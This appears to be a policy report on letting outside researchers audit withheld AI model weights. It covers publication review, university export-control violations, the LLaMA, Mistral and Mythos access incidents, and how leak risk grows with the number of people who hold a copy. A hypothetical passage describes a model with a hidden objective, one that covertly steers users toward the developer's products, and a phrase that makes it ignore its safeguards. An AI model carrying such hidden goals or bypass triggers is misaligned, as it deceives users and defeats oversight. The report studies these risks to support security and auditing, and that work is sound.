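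The training insight is the hardest case. Suppose the group discovers from the activations that one unusual stage of training caused the hidden objective. Other developers need to know this to avoid the same mistake, but the finding may also reveal how the developer made its model so capable. The group should publish the causal finding and leave out the exact settings that the developer supplied. If nobody can separate the two, the group should still publish the finding, because preventing dangerous mistakes was the reason for granting access.

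Neither the developer nor the research group should have the final decision. The developer has a reason to call an embarrassing finding dangerous, and the group has a reason to underestimate the risk of its best result. A government veto would raise constitutional problems and add a third party with its own interests. Instead, the two sides could choose a three-person panel before the project starts: a security specialist, an AI researcher with no ties to either side, and a lawyer. The panel would see the complete draft and have 10 days to settle any objection. It could keep only security vulnerabilities and secrets supplied by the developer out of the paper. If it missed the deadline, the group could publish.

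Suppose the group finds that the model quietly steers users toward the developer's other products, and that a certain phrase makes it ignore its safeguards. By day 30 the developer objects to the draft including the number of layers in the model, the phrase and the claim about steering. On day 40 the panel removes the number of layers, holds back the phrase until day 90 and rejects the objection to the claim about steering. The group publishes the paper that day without the phrase.

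The exclusion wouldn't cover the phrase until day 90, because the panel's power to withhold it goes beyond the two reviews that BIS accepts. If an export control applied to the phrase before then, the US persons who knew it would have to stop discussing it with their four foreign colleagues, even if one of them had discovered it. The rest of the paper would be unaffected.

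## How universities have broken export rules

It is hard for a research group to keep a rule that lets only some of its members see material. The University of Tennessee had such a rule on a military project in the 2000s, and a professor went to prison after it was broken. Most known violations by universities were much less serious. In several, labs mailed biological samples without a license. Some of the same mistakes would do far more harm with a file of model weights.

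### The drone project at Tennessee

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering, was an expert on plasma, the electrically charged gas inside a neon sign. In 2004, the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that Roth partly owned, to design plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. Roth consulted on the project. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard his case, describes what followed in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011).

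The contract for the second phase barred foreign nationals, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied. He still proposed bringing in two of his graduate students, an American and a Chinese national named Xin Dai. The company's Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's, objected to Dai, so they divided the work. The American would handle the controlled data at the company, and Dai would work at the university without it. Dai eventually got the company's weekly reports anyway. He also worked with a test device built for the project, and an Iranian student had access to the device several times.

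Roth later wanted the Iranian student to replace Dai. Sherman resisted, so Roth went to the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, and told her that the project was military but its subject was already public and therefore uncontrolled. She concluded that the data were controlled and told him so by email and phone. She also warned him not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

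Dai left the project at that point, but Roth ignored the warning about the trip. In May 2006 he flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop containing a funding proposal that included controlled information from Boeing. While there, he had Dai email him a paper with more project data at a Chinese professor's address.

In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of 15 illegal exports, conspiracy and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011, but the judges did not explain how investigators had found out about the violations. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal that October, according to Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011).

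Roth argued that the work wasn't yet military, because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The court answered that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final goal is military. He also argued that he could not have broken the law willfully unless he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful. An honest mistake would not have been a crime, but Witherspoon's warnings made it hard for Roth to claim he had made one.

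The divided project at Tennessee is uncomfortably similar to the proposal to show a developer's source code only to the four US persons in the hypothetical group. The division failed even though the company, the university and the contract had all identified the right person to exclude. Witherspoon also gave Roth the right advice, but by then there was nothing else to stop him from using the flash drive. A custodian of weights needs machines that prevent researchers from copying the weights to a drive, whatever the researchers have agreed to.

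### Shipments from Lowell, Princeton and Indiana

The Center for Atmospheric Research at the University of Massachusetts Lowell sent two shipments to Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO, in 2007. The first contained antennas and cables worth $12,480, and the second an atmospheric testing device worth $191,870. According to BIS's *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell*, all the items were in the residual class EAR99. But SUPARCO had been on the Entity List since 1998 because of its suspected role in nuclear or missile work, so both shipments needed a license.

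In 2013 the university settled without admitting or denying the charges. BIS set a $100,000 penalty but suspended it for two years, and would then waive it if the university had committed no further violations.

The equipment seems to have been for open science. In *Cloudy, with a Chance of Fines*, a talk to university research administrators, Burns (2013) connected the shipments to a published joint study of the upper atmosphere over Karachi and Islamabad. He also raised the question of fundamental research, though the exclusion for such research would not have covered the hardware. Burns thought the university had probably reported itself, but he was guessing, because BIS no longer included that information in its settlement papers.

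Princeton's violations were more routine. BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021) lists 37 alleged exports of animal pathogens, including genetically recombined ones, between November 2013 and March 2018. The samples were worth about $27,000 and went to research institutions abroad without the required licenses. Princeton reported itself, paid $54,000 and agreed to one external and one internal audit.

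A lawyer writing on JD Supra points out that most of the recipients were in countries closely allied with the United States, and that BIS did not allege any meaningful threat to national security. But exporting without a required license is a violation whatever the purpose of the shipment.

Indiana University's Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center supplies fruit flies to laboratories, and some of its strains carried a gene for one part of the toxin ricin. Between 2017 and 2021, the center made 42 unlicensed shipments of these flies to 30 institutions in 16 destinations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US University Dodges Fine After Disclosing Export Violations to BIS*. The shipments were worth about $580 in total, and no recipient was on a government list of concern.

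BIS (2024) acknowledged that the flies had never endangered public health. The university could have been fined about $15.3 million, at the maximum of $364,992 per violation. It paid no fine because it reported itself and cooperated. It had to train its administrators and give two presentations about its mistake to others in the field, and it risked losing some export privileges if it broke the rules again within a year.

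The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to harm. Indiana University's 42 violations probably harmed nobody, while a single unlicensed copy of a model's weights could end containment.

### Employees who evaded the rules

Jonathan Soong's case is more like a theft of weights than the case of the mailed samples, because it involved software that a recipient could use immediately. Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), which sold licenses for the US Army's flight control software under a contract with NASA. His job included checking customers against the Entity List. The Justice Department says he knowingly sold a package to Beihang University in Beijing, which was on the list, and used an intermediary to avoid detection. Beihang had been listed because of its work on military rockets and drones.

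Soong had taken online export control training every year, and his other duties included generating the software licenses and sending the software, on disks or by download, according to the charges the Justice Department (2022) filed. The person who decided whether a customer could have the software could therefore also deliver it. In July 2018 he arranged for someone to forward the passcodes to Beihang, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's account when he pleaded guilty.

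The Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association* dates Soong's misconduct from April 2017 to September 2020. It was discovered after NASA asked about sales to buyers in China. Soong lied to USRA and fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyers, but he confessed after the association's lawyers investigated further. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison in 2023. USRA had reported him within days of learning that his conduct was willful, and prosecutors decided in 2025 not to charge the association. Export Compliance Daily (2025) adds that USRA repaid $94,000 of his salary and $161,000 in sales proceeds he had embezzled.

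Companies have also broken the deemed export rule. FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule* describes two California settlements from 2004. In one, two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee of New Focus had seen controlled manufacturing technology without licenses. The company discovered this only because it hired lawyers to investigate after customs officers stopped some of its amplifiers on their way abroad. It reported the deemed exports and paid $200,000 to settle the whole case.

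Prosecutors alleged that Suntek Microwave and its president, Charlie Kuan, deliberately showed controlled technology to three Chinese visitors so that they could learn it and take it home. BIS also charged Suntek with training Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing techniques without licenses. Suntek and Kuan pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The company received a criminal fine of more than $339,000, a 20-year export ban and a $275,000 civil penalty, which BIS suspended because the company had already gone out of business.

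New Focus discovered releases inside its building after a package was stopped, and might never have looked otherwise. A research program that stores weights on hosted machines may ship no packages, so it can't count on a similar accident to reveal releases.

### Georgia Tech's missing safeguards

A more recent university case concerned cybersecurity rather than exports. In September 2025, according to the Justice Department, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle claims that it had failed to meet security requirements in contracts with the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Two whistleblowers had brought the claims in a 2022 lawsuit.

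The Astrolavos Lab, where the failures allegedly occurred, specializes in cybersecurity. According to the complaint published by the Justice Department, the lab held sensitive defense information without a plan for protecting it, and the professor in charge resisted the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reports that the lab also allegedly did not install, update or run antivirus tools on its computers. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

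If the allegations were accurate, the lab's technical skill didn't make it careful, which would be a bad sign for a plan that relied on AI safety researchers to police themselves because they understand the danger. The case also shows the value of insiders who are willing to complain. No automatic alert goes out when antivirus software was never installed, and an outside auditor who reads only the written policy may not notice that it's missing.

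### What universities report about themselves

BIS encourages universities to report their own violations. In August 2024 it summarized ten years of these reports in *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia*.

| Type of violation | Disclosures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical exports | At least 12 | Staff didn't know the rules for small samples |
| Exports to organizations on the Entity List | At least 9 | Staff didn't check everyone involved, or didn't check again before shipping |
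| Deemed exports | At least 9 | Universities misunderstood the rule and had weak internal controls |
| Missing or inaccurate export filings | 6 | Staff didn't know the filing requirements |
| Poor records | 3 | Staff had too little training |
| Misuse of an exception for temporary exports | 2 | Universities misunderstood its conditions |

That makes at least 41 disclosures, assuming BIS put each one in only one category. One of the last two involved infrared cameras that someone carried out of the country by hand.

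The nine deemed export disclosures are the most relevant to research on weights. They involved technology for electronics, telecommunications and information systems, and aerospace. In four cases, the recipients were Iranian nationals. The universities responded by requiring training and setting up systems to track which foreign nationals had access to controlled technology.

BIS attributes nearly all of these violations to confusion or poor procedures. That is plausible, but universities have a reason to say so, since a willful violation can be a crime. A university's disclosure is also unlikely to include a deliberate release that a researcher hid from the university. Training may be a good remedy for confusion, but Soong broke the rules despite his annual courses.

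### How investigators choose universities

The government can examine only a small fraction of what leaves the country. A BIS enforcement chief once said the bureau had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, compared with more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021. That is more than 200,000 exports per agent, not counting conversations in laboratories.

Investigators therefore spend much of their time with universities on prevention. In 2022, GAO examined how BIS's enforcement arm, the FBI, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decided which universities to approach. It interviewed officials at 15 field offices, five from each agency, and found that none of the agencies had assessed the risks thoroughly.

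BIS had not identified any risk factors to guide its field offices. The offices chose universities using leads, local knowledge and tips from other agencies, and officials at three of the five offices said they lacked the tools or staff to analyze the available data. ICE had ranked about 150 universities, but by only one risk factor, and by September 2021 it had not shared the ranking with all its offices. The FBI had sent guidance to all 56 of its field offices, also based on one factor, which GAO thought might not reflect the real risk. The agencies accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

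BIS agents made 68 outreach visits to universities in fiscal years 2016 through 2020, and ICE agents made 186. The FBI couldn't provide a figure. Even if BIS never visited the same university twice, it would have reached less than a quarter of the 292 universities from which GAO drew its 2020 sample. The visits were briefings, so an agent could leave without learning whether the university followed its own rules.

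In June 2022, BIS began a more focused program to help universities, and by August 2024 it had approached more than 20 of them about joining, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says*. That help may since have become harder to get. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe heavy staff turnover at BIS and less contact with the public.

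The Pentagon ordered some universities to review their foreign ties, and those reviews may soon reveal more violations. The universities had to report by August 31, 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the reviews could turn up relationships relevant to export controls.

### Which mistakes would recur with weights

| Mistake | Known examples | With weights | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
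| Believing that research is exempt | Roth's claim that his subject was public | Likely; researchers may treat the model as ordinary data | A contract that names the weights and everything derived from them |
| Sending material without checking it | Princeton, Indiana | Likely as uploads, rarely as packages | One exit for all files, with a reviewer |
| Missing a restricted recipient | UMass Lowell | Less likely with eight named people, though their jobs can change | A new check before each stage of access |
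| Evading the rules knowingly | Roth, Soong, Suntek | Possible, and one success is enough | Technical limits, and separate people to request and approve transfers |

A fruit fly center exists to mail flies, and its staff had no obvious reason to think that a $14 vial was different from the previous one. Machine learning researchers share code, adapters and altered models just as casually. In the invented group, someone could easily upload a fine-tuned derivative to a collaborator's folder because they do that with every other model.

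A custodian of withheld weights could also make much the same mistake as UMass Lowell, since the weights are presumably EAR99 today, like the antennas. Even if the custodian checked the eight researchers in January, it could make this mistake in June if one of them had since taken a post at a listed university.

Deliberate evasion is rarer in the recorded cases but matters most for containment. Soong could both approve a buyer and deliver the software. In the hypothetical group, the equivalent would be a member who both writes the analysis code and approves the files it sends out. Requiring a second person's approval would not stop two people working together, but it would have made Soong's scheme much harder.

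Princeton's shipments went on for more than four years, and Soong's misconduct lasted more than three. Late discovery is often tolerable in export control, because a university that finds an unlicensed shipment of flies can apply for licenses before it sends any more. But discovering after three years that someone had copied a model's weights would help only with punishing the thief and protecting the next model.

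### What the record can't show

The known cases are a small and unusual sample of all violations. The number disclosed depends on how many violations occur, how often universities notice them, and how often they report the ones they notice. BIS received about nine disclosures of deemed exports in ten years. That count is equally consistent with about 90 violations, if universities noticed and reported one in ten, and about 9,000, if they noticed and reported one in a thousand.

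Other evidence doesn't narrow down the violation rate much. GAO cites a 2006 report in which American counterintelligence officials said they believed that a significant amount of protected technology left the country each year after being released to foreign nationals in the United States, but this is a belief rather than a count. GAO also reports that more than two million foreign students and scholars were at US universities in 2019, but most of them presumably never worked with controlled technology. Calculating a violation rate would require knowing how many did, and nobody seems to know.

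The sample is also biased toward physical objects. BIS's settlements with UMass Lowell, Princeton and Indiana all concerned objects, but this may only be because objects are easier to trace. An auditor can find the invoice and courier's receipt for a mailed pathogen years later, while a conversation about a controlled design usually leaves no record.

Self-reporting also biases the public record. Princeton and Indiana reported themselves, as did USRA after NASA's questions led it to Soong. Because BIS reduces penalties for organizations that come forward, the record probably overrepresents careful universities that found their own mistakes, compared with careless ones that never looked. A university with no known violations could therefore be very good or very bad at compliance.

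A custodian of weights can do better because it can test how well it detects theft. Suppose it hires people to try to copy a harmless dummy file the same size as the weights, without warning the staff who watch the logs. If the staff catch 16 of 20 attempts, the custodian can estimate d, the chance of detecting an attempt, at about 80%. The export agencies have never had such an estimate for universities. If the staff catch all 20, the true chance of missing an attempt could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The custodian would also learn little from these tests about methods its testers hadn't thought of.

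### Prosecutions that collapsed

The government has also made the opposite mistake of treating scientists as threats on weak evidence. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018, partly to prosecute more cases of trade secret theft and economic espionage. According to GAO, critics objected that the indicted researchers were mostly charged with making false statements or hiding ties to Chinese institutions, rather than with theft or spying.

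One of those prosecutions was of Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at Tennessee, Roth's old university. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his work for a Chinese university from NASA. The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 Thomas Varlan, the judge who had sent Roth to prison, acquitted Hu. The university had already fired Hu but later gave him his job back. The case against him concerned what he had written on forms, whereas Roth had ignored explicit warnings and carried military data abroad.

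The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. iNFOnews' *Professor, NASA researcher pleads guilty in China ties case* reports that prosecutors had dropped or lost multiple cases against academics over the previous year, and that critics had complained of anti-Asian bias and a chilling effect on collaboration. Members of Congress, Asian American organizations and university researchers raised similar concerns, according to GAO. These complaints don't show how many projects scientists abandoned, but a chilling effect is plausible, because a researcher who has watched a colleague lose a job over a disclosure form has good reason to avoid foreign partners, even for lawful work.

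Hiding an affiliation is different from stealing technology, and a program that treats them alike will punish the wrong people. The initiative's defenders can fairly reply that agencies need honest disclosures to judge conflicts of interest, and that some cases succeeded. The professor in the iNFOnews article was first charged with wire fraud, conspiracy and false statements, then pleaded guilty to different charges in a deal with prosecutors. The judge sentenced him to the roughly 13 months he had already spent in custody, a $20,000 fine and $86,876 in restitution.

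An access program for weights could repeat this mistake with its security logs. Suppose the monitoring system wrongly flags an honest researcher in 1% of weeks. Eight people working for 26 weeks make 208 person-weeks, so the custodian should expect about two false alarms. If there is a 1% chance that one of the eight will try to steal the model, and the system would always catch the attempt, false alarms will on average outnumber real ones by about 200 to one.

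The custodian should still respond to every alarm, because the harm from missing a real one could be permanent. But it can start by holding the outgoing files and asking for an explanation, which delays an honest researcher by an afternoon. It should have evidence about what someone did before suspending their access or telling their university or the FBI. It should also check whether it treats the same log entry differently when the name on it is Chinese.

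## How AI weights shared with researchers and partners have leaked

There are only a few publicly known cases of an AI developer giving outsiders weights it withheld from everyone else. Meta gave a model's weights to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week anyone could download them. A customer's employee leaked a Mistral model in January 2024. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four research partners in 2019 without any known leak, but it published the model soon afterward.

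### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that researchers couldn't do enough about problems such as bias and misinformation because few had full access to large models. Academics and people at government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories anywhere in the world could apply for a copy. Meta decided on applications case by case, and its license allowed only noncommercial research.

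Meta seems to have screened applicants lightly. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* cites many Reddit comments that Meta gave access without much questioning. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but Meta had little time to vet anyone before a download link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan on March 3.

The link was to a torrent, which people download from one another, so Meta had no single website to shut down. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save bandwidth. Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its approach to sharing. It also sent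 takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline.

The Analytics India Magazine article also claims that the leaker left an identifying code, meant for tracing leaks, in the files. It gives no source for this, and Meta does not seem to have publicly named anyone.

In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was now "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still couldn't easily use it, but any malicious actor who looked for it could.

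In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. They accepted that a full copy allows research that is harder to do on closed systems. They cited only fairly minor misuse of the model, such as automated Tinder conversations, but expected spammers and criminals to adopt it.

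### The Mistral model

Around January 28, 2024, someone posted the files of an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training in September 2023, so the leak came at most about four months after the first customer received a copy.

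Mensch said the leaked version was compressed and watermarked, meaning that it carried a hidden mark. Mistral may have used the mark to identify the customer, though Mensch didn't confirm that. He called the model old and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding its removal.

The accounts of the leak don't describe the contract or any vetting of the customer's staff. Mistral had chosen the customer but not the employee who leaked the model. A developer that approves a university faces the same risk unless it also approves each person who can access the weights.

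### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. It chose four partners to study the risks: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that each partner got the model under a legal agreement, access to an interface for generating text, or both.

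The negotiations were extensive, and the contract was much stricter than Meta's license. A partner could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it to anyone else. It had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI each manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was small.

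The agreement would have been a poor fit for the fundamental research exclusion, because a sponsor's power to block a paper for safety goes beyond the two reviews that BIS accepts. Unlimited liability gives a university a strong reason to be careful, but paying damages would not remove a leaked file from the internet.

No leak from the partners is known, which is encouraging but proves little, because OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. A leaker would also have gained little, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

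### Outsiders who reached a hosted model

The best-documented case from 2026 involved hosted access. In April, Anthropic let about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use Claude Mythos Preview to improve their security before any wider release. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

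In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor. Information from an earlier breach at an AI training startup also helped the group. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported.

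The accounts describe people using the model, not copying its weights, although the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls the incident a leak. Anthropic could therefore still cut off their access, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA. But Anthropic could do so only after noticing them, and the group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that this made something like this almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that is a guess, since the forum group had help from an insider.

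Staff are a risk too. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers drew this lesson from an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI. A recording is closer to a leak of know-how than to a copied model, so the case is better evidence of the risk from insiders than of how secure weights are.

### What so few cases can tell a custodian

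| | GPT-2 (2019) | LLaMA (2023) | Mistral (2024) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of access | A copy, a hosted interface or both | A copy | A copy | Hosted |
| Screening | Four chosen organizations | Case-by-case applications | A few chosen customers | About 40 chosen companies |
| Contract | No sharing; regular reports; unlimited liability | Noncommercial research license | Not reported | Not reported |
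| Time to leak | No known leak | About a week | About four months at most | Same day, but only use of the model |
| Source traced | Does not apply | Not publicly | A customer's employee | A vendor's systems |
| What followed | OpenAI published the model | Takedown requests; a letter from senators | A request for credit | An investigation |

Two of the three shared copies leaked, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often shared copies leak. Leaks make news, while a company that lends a model to a partner and gets it back usually has no reason to announce it. Developers also trust outsiders with copies when they keep weights on contractors' machines, and nobody publishes a count of those arrangements.

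The leaked models were also easier to leak than the invented group's model would be. Neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have used anything like a full control plan, which would include graded vetting, a cap on outgoing data and logs that users can't edit.

A fourth case is harder to classify. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, but doesn't explain how. The leak could have come from a separate copy rather than through the hosted service, so it's weak evidence against hosting.

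Solaiman, who also led the GPT-2 report, considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles. The developer can't see whether someone has passed on a password or sent a colleague the weights. She still considers the restriction a useful barrier.

### Why weights need a lower failure rate than know-how

Export control can tolerate a fair number of unauthorized releases because know-how usually spreads slowly and incompletely. A student who left the camera lab for a rival would still need equipment, time and probably help from colleagues who knew other parts of the process.

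Suppose 100 people each know one-twentieth of what a rival needs, and one of them tells the rival. The rival gets 5% of it, and the lab can still protect the rest. If the same 100 people each have a copy of a model and one of them uploads it, the rival gets everything, even if the other 99 follow every rule.

This contrast has exceptions. Some know-how is written down, like the project reports Roth carried to China on a flash drive, and a weight file needs suitable hardware and someone who can run it. But LLaMA's hardware requirements fell quickly. The smallest version originally needed almost 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, and within days people had it running on a single consumer graphics card, according to Analytics India Magazine. The invented group's model would be much harder to run at home, but a rival company or a government would have the hardware.

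### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each person who could copy the weights has an independent chance *p* of leaking them in a given year. The weights stay contained only if none of the *n* holders leaks them, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, or one leak per holder every thousand years on average.

| People who could copy the file | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in three years | *p* needed for a 1% yearly chance |
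|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 0.084% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 13.9% | 0.020% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 77.7% | 0.002% |

With 500 holders, keeping the yearly risk of a leak to 1% would require each holder to have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of leaking the file in a year, one-fiftieth of the chance the example assumes. No vetting process could plausibly show that someone is that reliable.

The assumed 0.1% may also be too low. If Meta had approved 1,000 people by the time LLaMA leaked and one of them was responsible, the leak rate was 0.1% per person per week, or about 5% per year. But a single event can't establish a rate, and screening for a frontier model would surely be stricter.

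If a university kept a copy of the weights for the invented group, the eight researchers and perhaps four system administrators would become holders. If the developer instead kept the weights on its own machines, behind an interface that stopped the researchers from reading the file, none of these 12 people would become holders.

The developer's own staff are the bigger risk if 500 employees can already copy the file, since 12 more holders raise the yearly chance of a leak only from 39.4% to 40.1%. But the developer should then reduce the number of employees with access. If it got down to 50, the same 12 people would raise the chance from 4.9% to 6.0%. Keeping a copy on a campus would also add risk from the campus's weaker security, which the formula leaves out.

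### Where independence fails

Holders' risks are linked because many holders may use the same supplier, software or building, so one failure can expose all their copies. In the Mythos case, an earlier breach at one company helped outsiders reach a model through another company.

If 50 holders share a system with a 2% yearly chance of a breach that exposes the weights, the total yearly risk of a leak rises from 4.9% to 6.8%. Cutting the number of holders to 10 lowers it only to 3.0%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared system. At that point, the custodian would gain more by securing the system than by removing more holders.

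The same event can also affect every holder at once. When a model becomes famous, all of them may get more requests for copies and more attention from foreign intelligence services. Informal sharing can raise the number of holders above the official count, since a holder who sends the file to a colleague adds an unvetted holder.

Individual risks also differ, although that alone doesn't make them dependent. If 49 holders each have a 0.1% yearly risk of leaking and one has a 5% risk, the yearly chance of a leak is 9.5%, nearly double what it would be if all 50 had a 0.1% risk. Vetting that identifies this one person helps more than making everyone else slightly more reliable.

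### How long a leaked model matters

Newer models soon made the leaked ones less important. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the successor to LLaMA, which Meta released for research and commercial use in July 2023, less than five months after the leak. The Mistral model was already old by Mistral's standards when it leaked. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that other organizations had released larger models since August 2019, before OpenAI published its own largest version.

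If open-weight models would catch up with a withheld model in nine months, a custodian might need to keep its weights from leaking for only that long. With 50 holders and the same 0.1% annual chance of a leak per holder, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.7% over nine months, compared with 22% over five years.

But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so five years later, even if better models have appeared. A leak stops mattering much only when an attacker could get the same help from a model that is already public, and open-weight developers may hold back or remove those abilities.

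The known incidents also happened early, when access was most valuable. LLaMA leaked in about a week, and outsiders gained access to Mythos on the first day. A custodian should therefore be strictest at the start. It could keep everyone on hosted machines until open-weight models match the withheld one, including in its dangerous abilities. After that, it could consider giving the group a copy for experiments that are difficult to run on hosted machines.

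## Drafting an authorization for research on withheld weights

A contract between the developer and the university can settle vetting, data caps and publication, but it can't stop the government from barring some of the researchers from the machines. It also depends on the developer being willing to give them access. Other legal forms could protect the researchers better, though each excludes people in its own way.

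### Five legal vehicles

| Vehicle | Who decides | How fast | Who can be shut out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | The developer | Weeks or months of negotiation | Anyone the developer doesn't want | None against a refusal; the courts if someone breaks the contract |
| License for each person | BIS and other departments | About two months on average | Foreign persons | To the official who heads BIS |
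| License exception in the EAR | BIS writes it, and users judge whether they qualify | Months to write, then immediate | Anyone outside its terms | Very little |
| List of approved bodies | Commerce | Two weeks in June 2026 | Everyone not on the list | None known |
| Statute | Congress, then an agency | Probably years | Whomever Congress excludes | Whatever Congress provides |

Only the contract is fully available today. Withheld weights are presumably EAR99, so exporting them usually requires no license, and BIS would have to write a control before it could create an exception. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models in a holding category, 0Y521, once it had identified the technical features of concern. The same rule could exempt hosted research.

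That exemption would be fragile. The EAR let BIS suspend any license exception without notice, and the military-intelligence rule behind the June letter allows almost no exceptions. BIS would have to amend that rule too, or another letter like June's would override the exemption.

The list attached to the second June letter was much faster and didn't require individual applications. But it served organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and a university studying hidden objectives might never appear on one. Researchers whose employers weren't listed had no published criteria to meet or decision to appeal. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the original order was hampering legitimate defensive work.

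Court review is weak for anything BIS runs, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions. Review within the government can also be limited. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Passing a statute would be slow, but only a statute could guarantee the group court review.

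### The unpublished federal framework

The government already has a program for early access to frontier models. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

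White House officials finished the AI framework by their August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

People briefed by officials disclosed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the government's 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. Officials from several agencies share the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which would be less useful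 for finding out when a hidden objective first appeared in training.

The executive order offers researchers very little. It directs officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it doesn't provide for researchers to study the models themselves. Trusted partners are supposed to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The invented group could argue that its audit is secure innovation, but it has nowhere to check whether that reading would be accepted.

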